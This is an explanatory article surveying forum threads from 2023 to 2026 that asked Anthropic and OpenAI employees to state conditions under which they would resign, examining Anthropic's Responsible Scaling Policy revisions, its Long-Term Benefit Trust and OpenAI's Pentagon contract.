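# LessWrong threads asking Anthropic and OpenAI staff what would make them resign

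## What the threads asked for

LessWrong is a public discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, founded in 2009 for essays on how to reason better. Its main subject is now AI, especially the fear that systems more capable than people could escape human control. A sister site, the Alignment Forum, carries technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Many of the same people write on the Effective Altruism Forum. Staff of the leading AI companies read these sites, and some comment under their own names. Since 2023 a few users have used this unusual access to ask what would make those staff stop work or leave. Most of the questions have gone to people at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and fewer to people at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

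Many people who work on safety at these companies think their own employer may help cause a catastrophe. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and appealed to other researchers at the labs, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but did not resign. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

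In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained the move by saying that working at Anthropic might be the best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well, and that the idea was plausible enough to be worth testing. Carlsmith also thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction, and that everyone who takes a job there should face this. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, lists closeness to the work near the top of its reasons in favour, since insiders see how companies build and release frontier models. Others argue for staying because, if a worried researcher leaves, the company will hire someone about as able who worries less.

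All of these arguments for staying depend on the insider having some influence, the company being better than its rivals, or the work at least doing more good than harm. Any of that could stop being true, and the people posting the forum questions are trying to find out whether employees know how they would recognize it.

### Two Anthropic safeguards

Two of Anthropic's own arrangements come up repeatedly in these exchanges. One is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how Anthropic will manage catastrophic risk from its models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels and tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It committed to having matching safeguards ready before moving up a level, and to pausing if they were not ready. Anthropic wrote these rules for itself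 and can rewrite them. It has done so several times, and the most recent major revision was version 3, in February 2026.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees that holds a special class of Anthropic shares. Those shares let the trustees appoint a majority of the board, and the company cannot ordinarily remove that right without their consent. The choice of directors matters because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest and the company's mission against shareholders' profits. An Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong in 2025 that the company also consults the trustees on changes to the RSP and sends them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. A critic in the same thread accepted that the trust had this power on paper but doubted that the trustees used it. They had made their appointments late and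 left seats empty, and the critic thought the directors they chose lacked the expertise and time for serious oversight.

### Hard lines and soft lines

A resignation condition, which forum users also call a red line, is an event or judgement that an employee says in advance would make them quit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, whose partial list from September 2025 is the fullest public answer so far, distinguishes hard lines from soft ones. A hard line is an event that others could check, such as the abolition of the trust. A soft line depends on the employee's own judgement, such as concluding that the company has become bad for the world.

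In practice the two overlap. "I will quit if the company breaks its safety policy" sounds like a hard commitment, but somebody still has to decide what counts as breaking the policy, and the company can change it first.

Conditions also differ in who knows about them. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum resolved to outline the situations that should lead to leaving a major project, ideally before starting it, and to share the notes with a trusted person where possible. Private notes like these may help the person who wrote them, but outsiders can compare a promise with what happens only if it is public.

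Another user of that forum wanted a public version with yellow lines, at which an employee would seriously consider reversing course, and red lines, at which they would commit in advance to doing so, so that later pressure would have less influence. The same commenter suggested living well below a lab salary and keeping enough friends outside the company. All three measures address the worry that an employee who has to decide in a few years will by then have grown used to the money and the company.

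### Two requests that are easy to confuse with this one

Many forum users ask lab staff to resign immediately, without setting conditions. *Do you work at an AI lab?* makes this request in the plainest terms and includes a resignation email with blanks for the names. People who hold this view think any sensible condition for resigning has already been met, so asking about future ones is a distraction. In the replies, one commenter put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50 percent but still thought worried researchers should stay, partly because of who would replace them and partly so that they would be in place when many lab workers press their bosses for a pause. Others in the thread proposed a strike or a union.

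The other related request was for safety researchers at the labs to say publicly that they would support a halt to the race towards superintelligence. LessWrong users debated it in 2025. One supporter argued that lab staff often say in public that AI carries risks, but hardly any say they would like the world to shut down every lab, including their own, and that policymakers notice this. The same supporter thought that even twelve respected people speaking out at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

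A stance of this kind is a view about what governments or the whole industry should do. A researcher can support a halt with no intention of ever leaving, or oppose one and still keep a strict list of reasons to quit. The two requests overlapped at one point in the debate, when the supporter, an outsider, in effect proposed a resignation condition for lab researchers. The supporter said that if a lab let alignment researchers give interviews only on condition that they never called the situation insane, even though they believed it was, then leaving and publicly giving that as the reason started to look like the better option.

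### The requests, from 2023 to 2026

The earliest version was a survey proposed in 2023, in a LessWrong thread about Google's investment in Anthropic. Users were arguing over how much the company's engineers cared about the risk of extinction. One said that the vast majority did, and would be happy to stop if the leadership told them to. Another suggested an anonymous survey of Anthropic's machine-learning engineers and researchers, perhaps forty or eighty people at the time. They would rate from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to comply "if Dario asked you to stop your work for 2 years" on full salary, with dismissal as the alternative. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.) A second item repeated the question for a world in which Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed one to three years from building artificial general intelligence. The proposer credited the idea to Habryka, who runs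 LessWrong and had suggested something like it a year earlier.

The proposed question makes stopping about as easy as it could be, since the boss asks for it, the pay continues and anyone who refuses loses their job. A high score would have shown that staff would obey an order to halt, but not whether they would resign if management wanted to carry on and they did not. The proposal was still stronger than most later requests in two ways, because anonymity would have protected candid answers and surveying everyone would have reached people who never post on forums. The proposer also saw that a result would soon be out of date if the company kept doubling in size every year or two.

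In September 2025 a critic published a long essay asking why the AI safety community still supported Anthropic, given its move from internal research towards selling models to Amazon and the military. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he strongly disagreed, and mentioned in passing that he would quit if the company crossed any of his "written lines". Another user asked, "what are your written lines?", adding that he didn't need to answer if he couldn't share them. This polite request got a more specific answer than any of the sterner ones.

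Late in 2025 Mikhail Samin put the question to Anthropic's whole staff. He had written a long indictment of the company's leadership, alleging broken or quietly weakened commitments, lobbying against regulation, and weak governance. It opened with questions for employees, including "Can you pre-register what kind of evidence would cause you to leave?" Scientists pre-register a study by recording their hypothesis and method before they see the data, so that they cannot adjust the test to fit the result. Samin also asked employees whether the leadership would be able to find a justification for dropping its promises when it really needed one. If so, an employee who doesn't pre-register, and waits to hear the justification before deciding what counts as a betrayal, may never conclude that there was one.

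Samin wanted employees to put the questions to themselves and to the people in charge, not to post their lists. He asked only Amodei and the board for public answers. He also asked employees in which worlds they would regret having worked on capabilities (making models more powerful), and how they would find out that they were living in one. That is arguably the harder exercise, because they need a way to notice that they are in such a world as well as a rule for what to do.

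OpenAI's staff faced their own test a few months later. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the department (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Employees of Google and OpenAI had meanwhile been signing a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that urged both companies to keep refusing the department's demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Signing the letter did not commit employees to resign if their companies agreed to the demands.

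OpenAI's staff were mostly asked for things other than their conditions for resigning, although this seemed the ideal moment to ask for those. On Hacker News, a technology forum, one user could not see how OpenAI employees who had signed the letter could keep working there. This challenged them to justify staying rather than asking what would make them leave, but one employee, in defending their decision, described what would change their mind.

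Boaz Barak (2026), who works at OpenAI, defended the deal with reservations in the LessWrong post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. Commenters pressed Barak on whether he had read the full contract, and on how likely OpenAI would be to prevent surveillance if the department acted in bad faith. One asked whether OpenAI would really terminate the contract if it had only an even chance of winning in court, which is a question about what would make the company end the deal rather than what would make Barak resign. Another thought that people doing alignment work for AI's owners should simply quit. Yet Barak also wrote in the post that OpenAI was not working with the department's intelligence agencies for the time being, and that its leaders had committed to announcing any change. An employee could have used that announcement to set a firm condition for resigning, and anyone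 could have checked it.

*OpenAI employees*, a LessWrong post from the same period, said many people that week were claiming that OpenAI's staff had a moral duty to resign immediately. It asked staff instead to stay and stop doing good work, overlooking bugs and putting their energy into office politics. Several commenters found this dishonest. One wrote that leaving over a disagreement was a far lower bar than "staying there and dishonorably trying to screw things up". Others compared the proposal to a work-to-rule strike.

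OpenAI's employees faced plenty of pressure but fewer direct questions than Anthropic's about what would make them resign. One likely reason is that Anthropic's staff cited the company's published commitments as grounds for trust, so it was natural to ask what would happen if those commitments failed. Many forum users had already given up on OpenAI. In an earlier discussion, one of them advised treating the company as a manipulative adversary by default and suggested that outsiders publish "stated terms" for working with it again. Those terms were for the company to meet and did not concern what its employees would tolerate.

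Two other proposals from 2026 addressed staff across the labs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* again proposed a survey, this time to find out whether lab employees would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge to stop work. Such a pledge binds only once enough others have made it, so nobody has to walk out alone. The trigger is what colleagues do, whereas Samin asked about evidence on the company.

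The last proposal followed an open letter in July on pacing AI development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 lab employees signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Signing was a public stance, but a fairly safe one once the employers had agreed. The writer of a small Substack newsletter thought the signers also owed the public regular, more personal statements of their red lines and of whether they would leave.

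The idea came from a conversation at a house party with a capabilities researcher from Anthropic, which the writer admitted to remembering poorly. The writer first suggested that lab researchers publish their red lines, but the researcher expected people to copy and paste something meaningless. The writer then proposed that employees publish a short statement every six months saying that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of working at the lab and had decided to stay or leave. The writer reasoned that people might post generic red lines in good faith and change their minds later, but that most would not claim to have reflected if they had not. This version does not require anyone to predict which events will matter. It also gives outsiders much less to check, since an employee could write "I have reflected and will stay" after almost anything the company did.

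As the two talked, the plan was scaled back to a private conversation every six months, on whatever terms the researcher liked. The researcher objected that it would feel like an inquisition and began to ask how the writer would like the same treatment, but stopped midway because the writer obviously would like it. They parted without exchanging contact details.

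## One Anthropic employee's conditions, and whether they were met

Zac Hatfield-Dodds joined Anthropic in 2021 because he thought this was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity. In his September 2025 reply to the long essay attacking the company, he wrote that he still thought so and would quit if that changed. He considered many of the essay's factual claims wrong but had no time to go through them. He wanted readers to know that someone with detailed views, based partly on non-public information, still strongly disagreed with the essay.

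When another user asked about his written lines, he explained that they were personal commitments. He had written some before he joined and others when topics such as the RSP and the LTBT came up. He wasn't comfortable giving a full or exact list, but he named four things that would lead him to quit:

- concluding that Anthropic was, on balance, bad for the world
- the abolition of the LTBT without a good replacement
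- a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it
- losing trust in the integrity of the leadership

He did not say which conditions were hard and which soft. The first and last are plainly soft. The one about abolishing the trust is nearly hard, although he would still have to judge whether the replacement was good. The one about the RSP is partly hard and partly soft. Anyone can compare the company's known conduct with a published policy, but "severe" and "wilful" require judgement, and whether Anthropic misled the public depends on what people believed and what the company did to make them believe it.

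He added notes to some of his soft lines on how to make the judgement. The most obvious, he wrote, was that he would not count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to avoid leaving or speaking out. Nobody else can check whether he follows this rule. Including donations matters because an employee who has promised money to charity can always argue that another year's pay will do more good than resigning.

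### The trust's power on paper and in practice

The first challenge was about the LTBT. A critic asked what he would do if the trust still existed but exercised no meaningful oversight, while Anthropic's leaders had strong control over who joined the board and were not really trying to change that. The critic thought this was already the case.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that the leadership did not control board appointments. Executives might have influence to the extent that the trustees took their advice, but the trust held the formal power to choose a majority of the board. In a footnote he allowed that this could change without the trustees' approval, through "extremely difficult amendments to the Trust arrangements". He trusted the current leaders, but he wanted something binding to stop the balance between profit and mission from shifting towards shareholders as the money grew and new people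 took over. He saw the trust as a backstop, so he was not troubled that it rarely did anything visible.

The critic accepted the point about formal control. By "strong control" the critic meant that the leadership had about as much influence over appointments as the trustees did, or influence comparable to (though probably less than) Sam Altman's over recent appointments to OpenAI's board. Several changes would have reassured the critic: a safety researcher employed by the trust whom Anthropic could not fire, some full-time trustees, and a statement from Dario Amodei to staff that he would not manoeuvre against a board that was trying to remove him. The critic still considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, but credited its executives for this.

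Hatfield-Dodds had served for about a decade on nonprofit boards and the committees that oversee them. He wrote that almost nobody in these discussions seemed to understand how such structures normally work, and left the thread. The critic replied that a trust working normally would be nowhere near enough for a company building something this dangerous.

They were worried about different failures. His condition covers the abolition of the trust. A trust that kept its shares but never used them against management would not trigger it, so he would have to rely on one of his soft lines.

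Outsiders also can't easily tell how secure the trust is. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers described a check on the trustees by a supermajority of stockholders, with a threshold that rises over time. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abrogate the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune still described this power as a "kill switch" in June 2026.

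The LessWrong user loops (2026) read the company's certificate of incorporation that October for *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Any such mechanism must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This is consistent with Hatfield-Dodds's footnote, but without the agreement, outsiders could not tell what "extremely difficult" meant in practice.

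Some details in the same post supported the critic. The trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and Amodei, as chief executive, would normally break any tie. For about five months, the trust was entitled to a majority but didn't have one. The trustees could have changed this by filling the seat. In the 2025 thread, a commenter who used to prepare presentations for boards had warned against drawing strong conclusions from empty seats, since a board may be waiting for a good candidate to sell shares in a competitor.

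Anthropic strengthened the trustees' position in one respect in April 2026. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company let them request outside reviews of its risk reports, gave them a veto over the choice of reviewers, and promised them regular briefings.

In October 2026 Anthropic set out new voting rights for its planned share offering in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public. The trust keeps the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that the share carrying this right has no expiry date. The seven co-founders receive a single new share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees receive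 stock with votes only on certain matters.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October, its trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

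None of this abolishes the trust, so Hatfield-Dodds's second condition has not been met. But if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the new share structure gives employees part of the power to overrule the trustees. Someone in Hatfield-Dodds's position may be able to vote to defend the trust before having to decide whether to resign over it.

### The February 2026 rewrite

The condition about the RSP faced a harder test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to pause back to the original policy. In version 2, that commitment had an exception. If a rival had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

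Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

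Anthropic replaced the general commitment to pause with a promise of more disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and whether it believes the benefits justify them.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then delay until it could match them.

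A commenter returned to Hatfield-Dodds's list and asked about the RSP rewrite. The commenter guessed that Hatfield-Dodds did not consider it a wilful violation, but could not see why. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but the commenter doubted that this counted for much if the company was always going to change the policy once it became too burdensome. The commenter also asked what would break the condition in spirit if the rewrite did not, short of Hatfield-Dodds deciding that Anthropic was bad for the world. He had already listed that separately, so the RSP condition seemed to the commenter to add nothing.

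Hatfield-Dodds answered that updating a policy and violating it "are completely different actions". He also rejected the suggestion about cost. He objected to version 2 because following it would not lead to good outcomes. Governments had done less about catastrophic risk than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. He thought version 3 was a better response to that situation. A revision he considered bad might well cross one of his two soft lines, on the company's effect on the world or the integrity of its leaders, but this one did not.

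He then gave five examples of a serious or wilful violation. One was going ahead on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals already pose, without approval from both the board and the trust. Under version 3, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally approve a Risk Report themselves, but they also need approval from the board and the trust when that argument plays a major role. Two others were breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead and knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report. The fourth was redacting too much of the copy sent to external reviewers, where the policy allows only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. The last was retaliating against an employee who reports noncompliance.

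The examples largely answer the complaint that the condition had no content of its own. Each is a specific act, and he could recognize most of them without first deciding whether Anthropic was good for the world. An employee is also in a good position to notice some of them, because Anthropic has promised to show its regular staff the full Risk Reports. Outsiders would probably learn of a misleading report or of retaliation only from an insider. The promise about being in the lead is the vaguest of the five, because Anthropic decides whether the evidence of a lead is clear and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

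However, all five are breaches of version 3, which Anthropic can also rewrite. The chief executive and the responsible officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic had changed the policy this way three more times by the end of May 2026, mostly to clarify it. In April, for example, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists a version 3.4, dated July 8.

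On Hatfield-Dodds's reading, a change made in this way cannot violate the policy, however much it removes. His condition applies only when Anthropic breaks its rules, so only his soft lines cover a decision to loosen them.

### The argument that Anthropic misled the public

A reply to his five examples took a different approach. It turned to the other half of his condition, "misleading the public about it", and argued roughly as follows:

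1. Hatfield-Dodds has said he would quit if Anthropic misled the public about the RSP.
2. Most people read the RSP as a promise, "we won't do this", at any rate where it dealt with releasing dangerous systems. They did not read it as "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first".
3. The second meaning was the true one.
4. Anthropic could easily have cleared up most of the confusion and did not.
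5. Letting a significant part of the public stay misled counts as misleading the public.

If all five steps hold, the condition was met. Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying the third step and saying that the promise was meant to last. The commenter argued that, in that case, Anthropic had also made an implied promise to keep honouring it, and the rewrite broke that implied promise. The commenter invited Hatfield-Dodds to accept that his condition had been met, argue that the public had understood the policy correctly, or deny that there was any implied promise.

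The commenter admitted that good data on the second step would be hard to get, and made a smaller claim instead, that there was substantial confusion among people concerned with AI safety. There is decent evidence for that. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the new version, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger had told a sceptic, rather sharply, that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were very clear. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important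 plans because of it.

Few people dispute the third step. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and that the company had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is also the best reply to the fourth step, because the exception was public. But publishing it would do little to correct the impression staff gave if they were describing a firmer promise in conversation.

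The fifth step depends on whether "severe or wilful" in Hatfield-Dodds's condition applies to misleading the public or only to violations, which he left open. The critic who questioned the trust's power had also asked him about this in September 2025. The critic believed that Anthropic had let an important and well-known misconception about the RSP stand because it suited the leadership, but did not consider this severe. Hatfield-Dodds answered the points about the trust but not these, and the critic had told him he need not reply.

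His answer would have mattered a lot in February. If only severe or wilful misleading counts, Anthropic's failure to correct people is not enough, and somebody would have to show that the company meant to leave them confused or that the confusion did serious harm. If any misleading counts, the condition is close to being met, given Karnofsky's concession.

The fallback argument about an implied promise is weaker, because a company that publishes a procedure for amending its policy has not obviously promised never to amend it. But his distinction between updating and violating the policy doesn't answer the main argument, since Anthropic could have followed every rule for changing the policy and still have misled people about how firm it was.

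As of September 2026, Hatfield-Dodds's comment history shows no answer. He had already said that he would read concrete suggestions for improving the policy and argue internally for any he agreed with, but that more public engagement was unlikely to be a good use of his time. In a later comment on another subject, he asked people to be careful in describing his statements, because loose paraphrases had caused him problems before and strongly discouraged him from engaging in public at all.

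He did report on two of his conditions in another comment, apparently from early 2026 and before the rewrite. He declined to discuss a message, citing confidentiality, but wrote that "per my red lines" he still trusted Anthropic's leadership and thought the company was, on balance, good for the world. In September 2026 his profile still described him as technical staff at Anthropic.

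## How other employees responded

Very few employees have publicly named anything that would make them leave. More than a thousand lab employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, but in these exchanges only two people besides Hatfield-Dodds came close to stating a condition. One was a self-described OpenAI employee on Hacker News, and the other was Carlsmith, whose clearest condition concerned his own freedom to write. Other employees may have conditions they haven't made public. Forum users learned of Hatfield-Dodds's lines only because he mentioned them in passing, years after he had written some of them.

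### A condition from OpenAI

The OpenAI employee answered the Hacker News challenge to people who had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" and stayed after the Pentagon deal. The employee opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and thought Anthropic had acted admirably. As they understood it, OpenAI's deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company was asking the government to offer its competitors the same terms, so they saw no reason to quit. If it turned out "that the deal is being misdescribed or that it won't be enforced", they wrote, "I can see why I should quit".

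This is weaker than a promise, since a person can see why they should quit and still stay. But it is specific, and the part about misdescription could work as a clear threshold for quitting, because anyone with access to the contract could compare it with the company's public account. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI argued that its limits on military use were more enforceable than Anthropic's had been, because its models would run only in the cloud, it would keep its own safety systems in place, and OpenAI staff with security clearance would stay involved.

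But OpenAI had published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders could not make the comparison. The employee hoped the company would release the relevant parts. A former OpenAI employee who still held shares already doubted the official account. They read Sam Altman's announcement to mean that the deal required "human responsibility" for autonomous weapons, and that the responsible human could be very far out of the loop.

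The part about enforcement is harder to apply because, as another user pointed out, nobody would tell the employee if OpenAI had quietly agreed not to check what the department did. A third user thought it convenient to wait for evidence that only the company could supply. The employee replied that other reasons, which they could not share, made the deal more palatable, and offered this as "very mild evidence that it's not all a big fat lie". One critic blamed the employee's unvested equity, meaning shares that an employee has been promised but loses by leaving before a set date. The employee conceded that they probably could not rid themselves of all bias.

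### Carlsmith and the cost of leaving

Carlsmith posted *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, shortly before he started work on Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. If he came to think that working at Anthropic was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave. He thought he was more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

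He was more definite about his writing. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there. He could publish anything else as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He recognised that informal pressure or being busy might still keep him quiet, and said that being unable to do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted would be "a strong reason to leave". This is not a firm commitment to resign, but readers would at least notice if he stopped publishing.

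The first condition on Hatfield-Dodds's list was concluding that Anthropic was bad for the world. For Carlsmith, that conclusion would not settle whether he should leave, because he thought a person could do good work inside a harmful organisation. He knew safety researchers at places he trusted much less whose choice to work there seemed right to him. He thought Anthropic was probably good on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

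He also worried that the company would change how he thought. He had already published many of his core views, and he planned to keep talking to people with different views. But he would not commit "to learning nothing that moves my worldview closer" to that of his new colleagues, because he did not see a strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. People who favour precommitment (binding oneself in advance) do mistrust their future conclusions, at least about an employer.

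Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his lifestyle and financial commitments so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A commenter asked why he was taking equity at all, arguing that someone who helps to judge Claude's character should not stand to lose huge sums if that judgement suggests further training or deployment is unsafe.

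In a long reply, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, that choosing safety in a decision as large as dropping out of the race could cost staff a lot of money, and that refusing equity would remove much of the problem. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, have security, fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to accept the equity for now, assuming he stayed long enough to receive it, and to give it up later if he changed his mind. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

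Under the plan, Carlsmith could afford to leave in the sense that he need not depend on the money to live, but leaving would still not be cheap. He would also be reconsidering the equity after spending time among colleagues who hold it too, though he intended to consult friends outside the company.

Another Anthropic employee in the thread thought equity was the wrong thing to worry about. They had pledged half of theirs to charity and could not recall ever thinking about its value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Because their colleagues would be giving far more to similar causes, they said they would have 99 percent of the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without shares. They thought social surroundings mattered much more, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times the effect of equity on how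 a person approached these questions. A reader objected that people do not notice everything that sways them. The employee agreed that outsiders should find this risk plausible but still thought equity had only a tiny effect on them.

Anthropic also matches its employees' donations. According to a comment in the same discussion, relatively early employees get a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity. Someone with $1 million in shares who pledges half would keep $500,000 and send $2 million to charity. Hatfield-Dodds's rule against counting pledged donations as a reason to stay can therefore apply to far more money than the employee would keep.

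### Staying without a condition

Boaz Barak defended the Pentagon deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, but without much enthusiasm. Barak would have preferred AI companies to work on science, healthcare and education before anything related to weapons or spying, and would rather a company other than OpenAI did that work if somebody had to. But Barak hoped the publicity would lead the industry to test for AI-enabled mass surveillance as seriously as it tests for help with biological weapons, and thought the deal should be judged mainly by the safeguards OpenAI built.

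The commenter asked whether Barak had read the full contract because OpenAI's leaders had already been mistaken about it a few times, and because later clauses in contracts often weaken earlier ones. Barak replied that the deal was highly unlikely to end up in court, and that a court case over mass surveillance would be a good way to expose it. When pressed to answer the other questions, Barak discussed autonomous weapons but did not say whether they had read the contract. An employee who has not read it would find it hard to apply the Hacker News condition.

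Another commenter attacked Barak for staying at a company that the commenter believed was helping the government wage an aggressive war. Barak answered that OpenAI was not helping with the current war in Iran, because its system had not yet been deployed. Barak also would not describe themselves as OK with the war, but thought it "a whole different matter" if a government used OpenAI's system to undermine democracy and stay in power indefinitely. That could serve as a resignation condition, though Barak did not say what they would do if it happened. The critic, who is not American, replied that alignment researchers had once worked for all humanity and now seemed less troubled by what the American government might do to foreigners.

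An OpenAI employee had also commented under Samin's post about Anthropic a few months earlier. They were glad to have Anthropic as a competitor because they did not want OpenAI to become a monopoly, and they thought many criticisms of both companies rested on "unrealistic and naive world views". They argued that leaders naturally change their minds in a field where everyone keeps learning. They did not want to debate this in the comments, and when someone asked where they would, they pointed to press coverage, panels, podcasts and Reddit sessions. One reader guessed that their underlying disagreement with Anthropic's critics was about the odds of catastrophe, since high odds would make otherwise reasonable compromises unacceptable.

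None of the staff who replied to Samin said what evidence would make them leave. Hatfield-Dodds, who was "so very tired of these threads", wrote that he still had written red lines but did not repeat them. A reader then asked whether his staying meant that, to his knowledge, Anthropic's leaders had never lied about anything substantial. That inference relied on his earlier statement that he would quit if he lost trust in the leadership.

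Another Anthropic employee answered a commenter who wanted staff to have a plan in case the leadership had secretly abandoned its mission. The employee considered a coordinated deception extremely implausible, partly because Anthropic was full of the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest. They thought it much more plausible that well-meaning leaders would hold biased beliefs, describe events in self-serving ways without feeling dishonest, or fail to supervise people who cared less about the mission. They suggested that employees ask whether these failures were bad enough to make their own work harmful. Samin said this was closer to what he had in mind. Hard lines are difficult to apply to such failures, since leaders can gradually become more biased without any single event that crosses a line.

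Holden Karnofsky gave a different reason for not naming a threshold. When an interviewer asked at what level of capability Anthropic would halt development, he said capability alone would not decide it. He was speaking only for himself, about what he would do if he ran such a company. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say "I don't want to be a part of this". In less clear cases he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether rivals and governments would respond or just laugh. He did not think he could draw a line in advance. A reader quoted this to Carlsmith and asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith, who thought dropping out might one day be right, does not seem to have answered.

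Employees can also speak openly about the danger without saying what would make them resign. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems and that the most senior employees were the most worried. He attributed the continued development of these systems to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Neither Marks nor Evan Hubinger named a resignation condition in the remarks Nolan quoted.

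The capabilities researcher at the house party came closest to refusing outright, expecting public red lines to become a "checkbox exercise". The researcher still accepted the risk, answering "Yes, of course" when the writer asked whether an AI system could cause human extinction within the next few decades. As the writer remembered it, the researcher had first defended working at Anthropic by saying that customers find its products valuable enough to pay for. The prediction about red lines may well be right if everyone at a large company has to publish some, but it does not fit Hatfield-Dodds's list, which was personal and specific.

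### Rules for people who stay

*OpenAI employees*, the post urging staff to stay but stop doing good work, led to an argument about what employees owe a company they have come to oppose. Its sternest critic thought every contract includes an unwritten understanding that neither side is trying to cheat the other. In the critic's view, someone who secretly works badly violates that understanding and deceives colleagues who think they are all on the same team, while someone who quits does neither. The critic also thought OpenAI's staff could easily leave and earn decent money elsewhere.

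Others thought this asked too much of employees, who agree to do certain work for pay but don't agree to advance whatever the chief executive thinks is good for the company. They saw a large difference between doing only what the job requires and planting flaws in the code. The post's writer replied that OpenAI had broken faith first, by recruiting people to a charitable project and then turning to profit and military work. The critic accepted the point as legitimate but thought the post should have made it.

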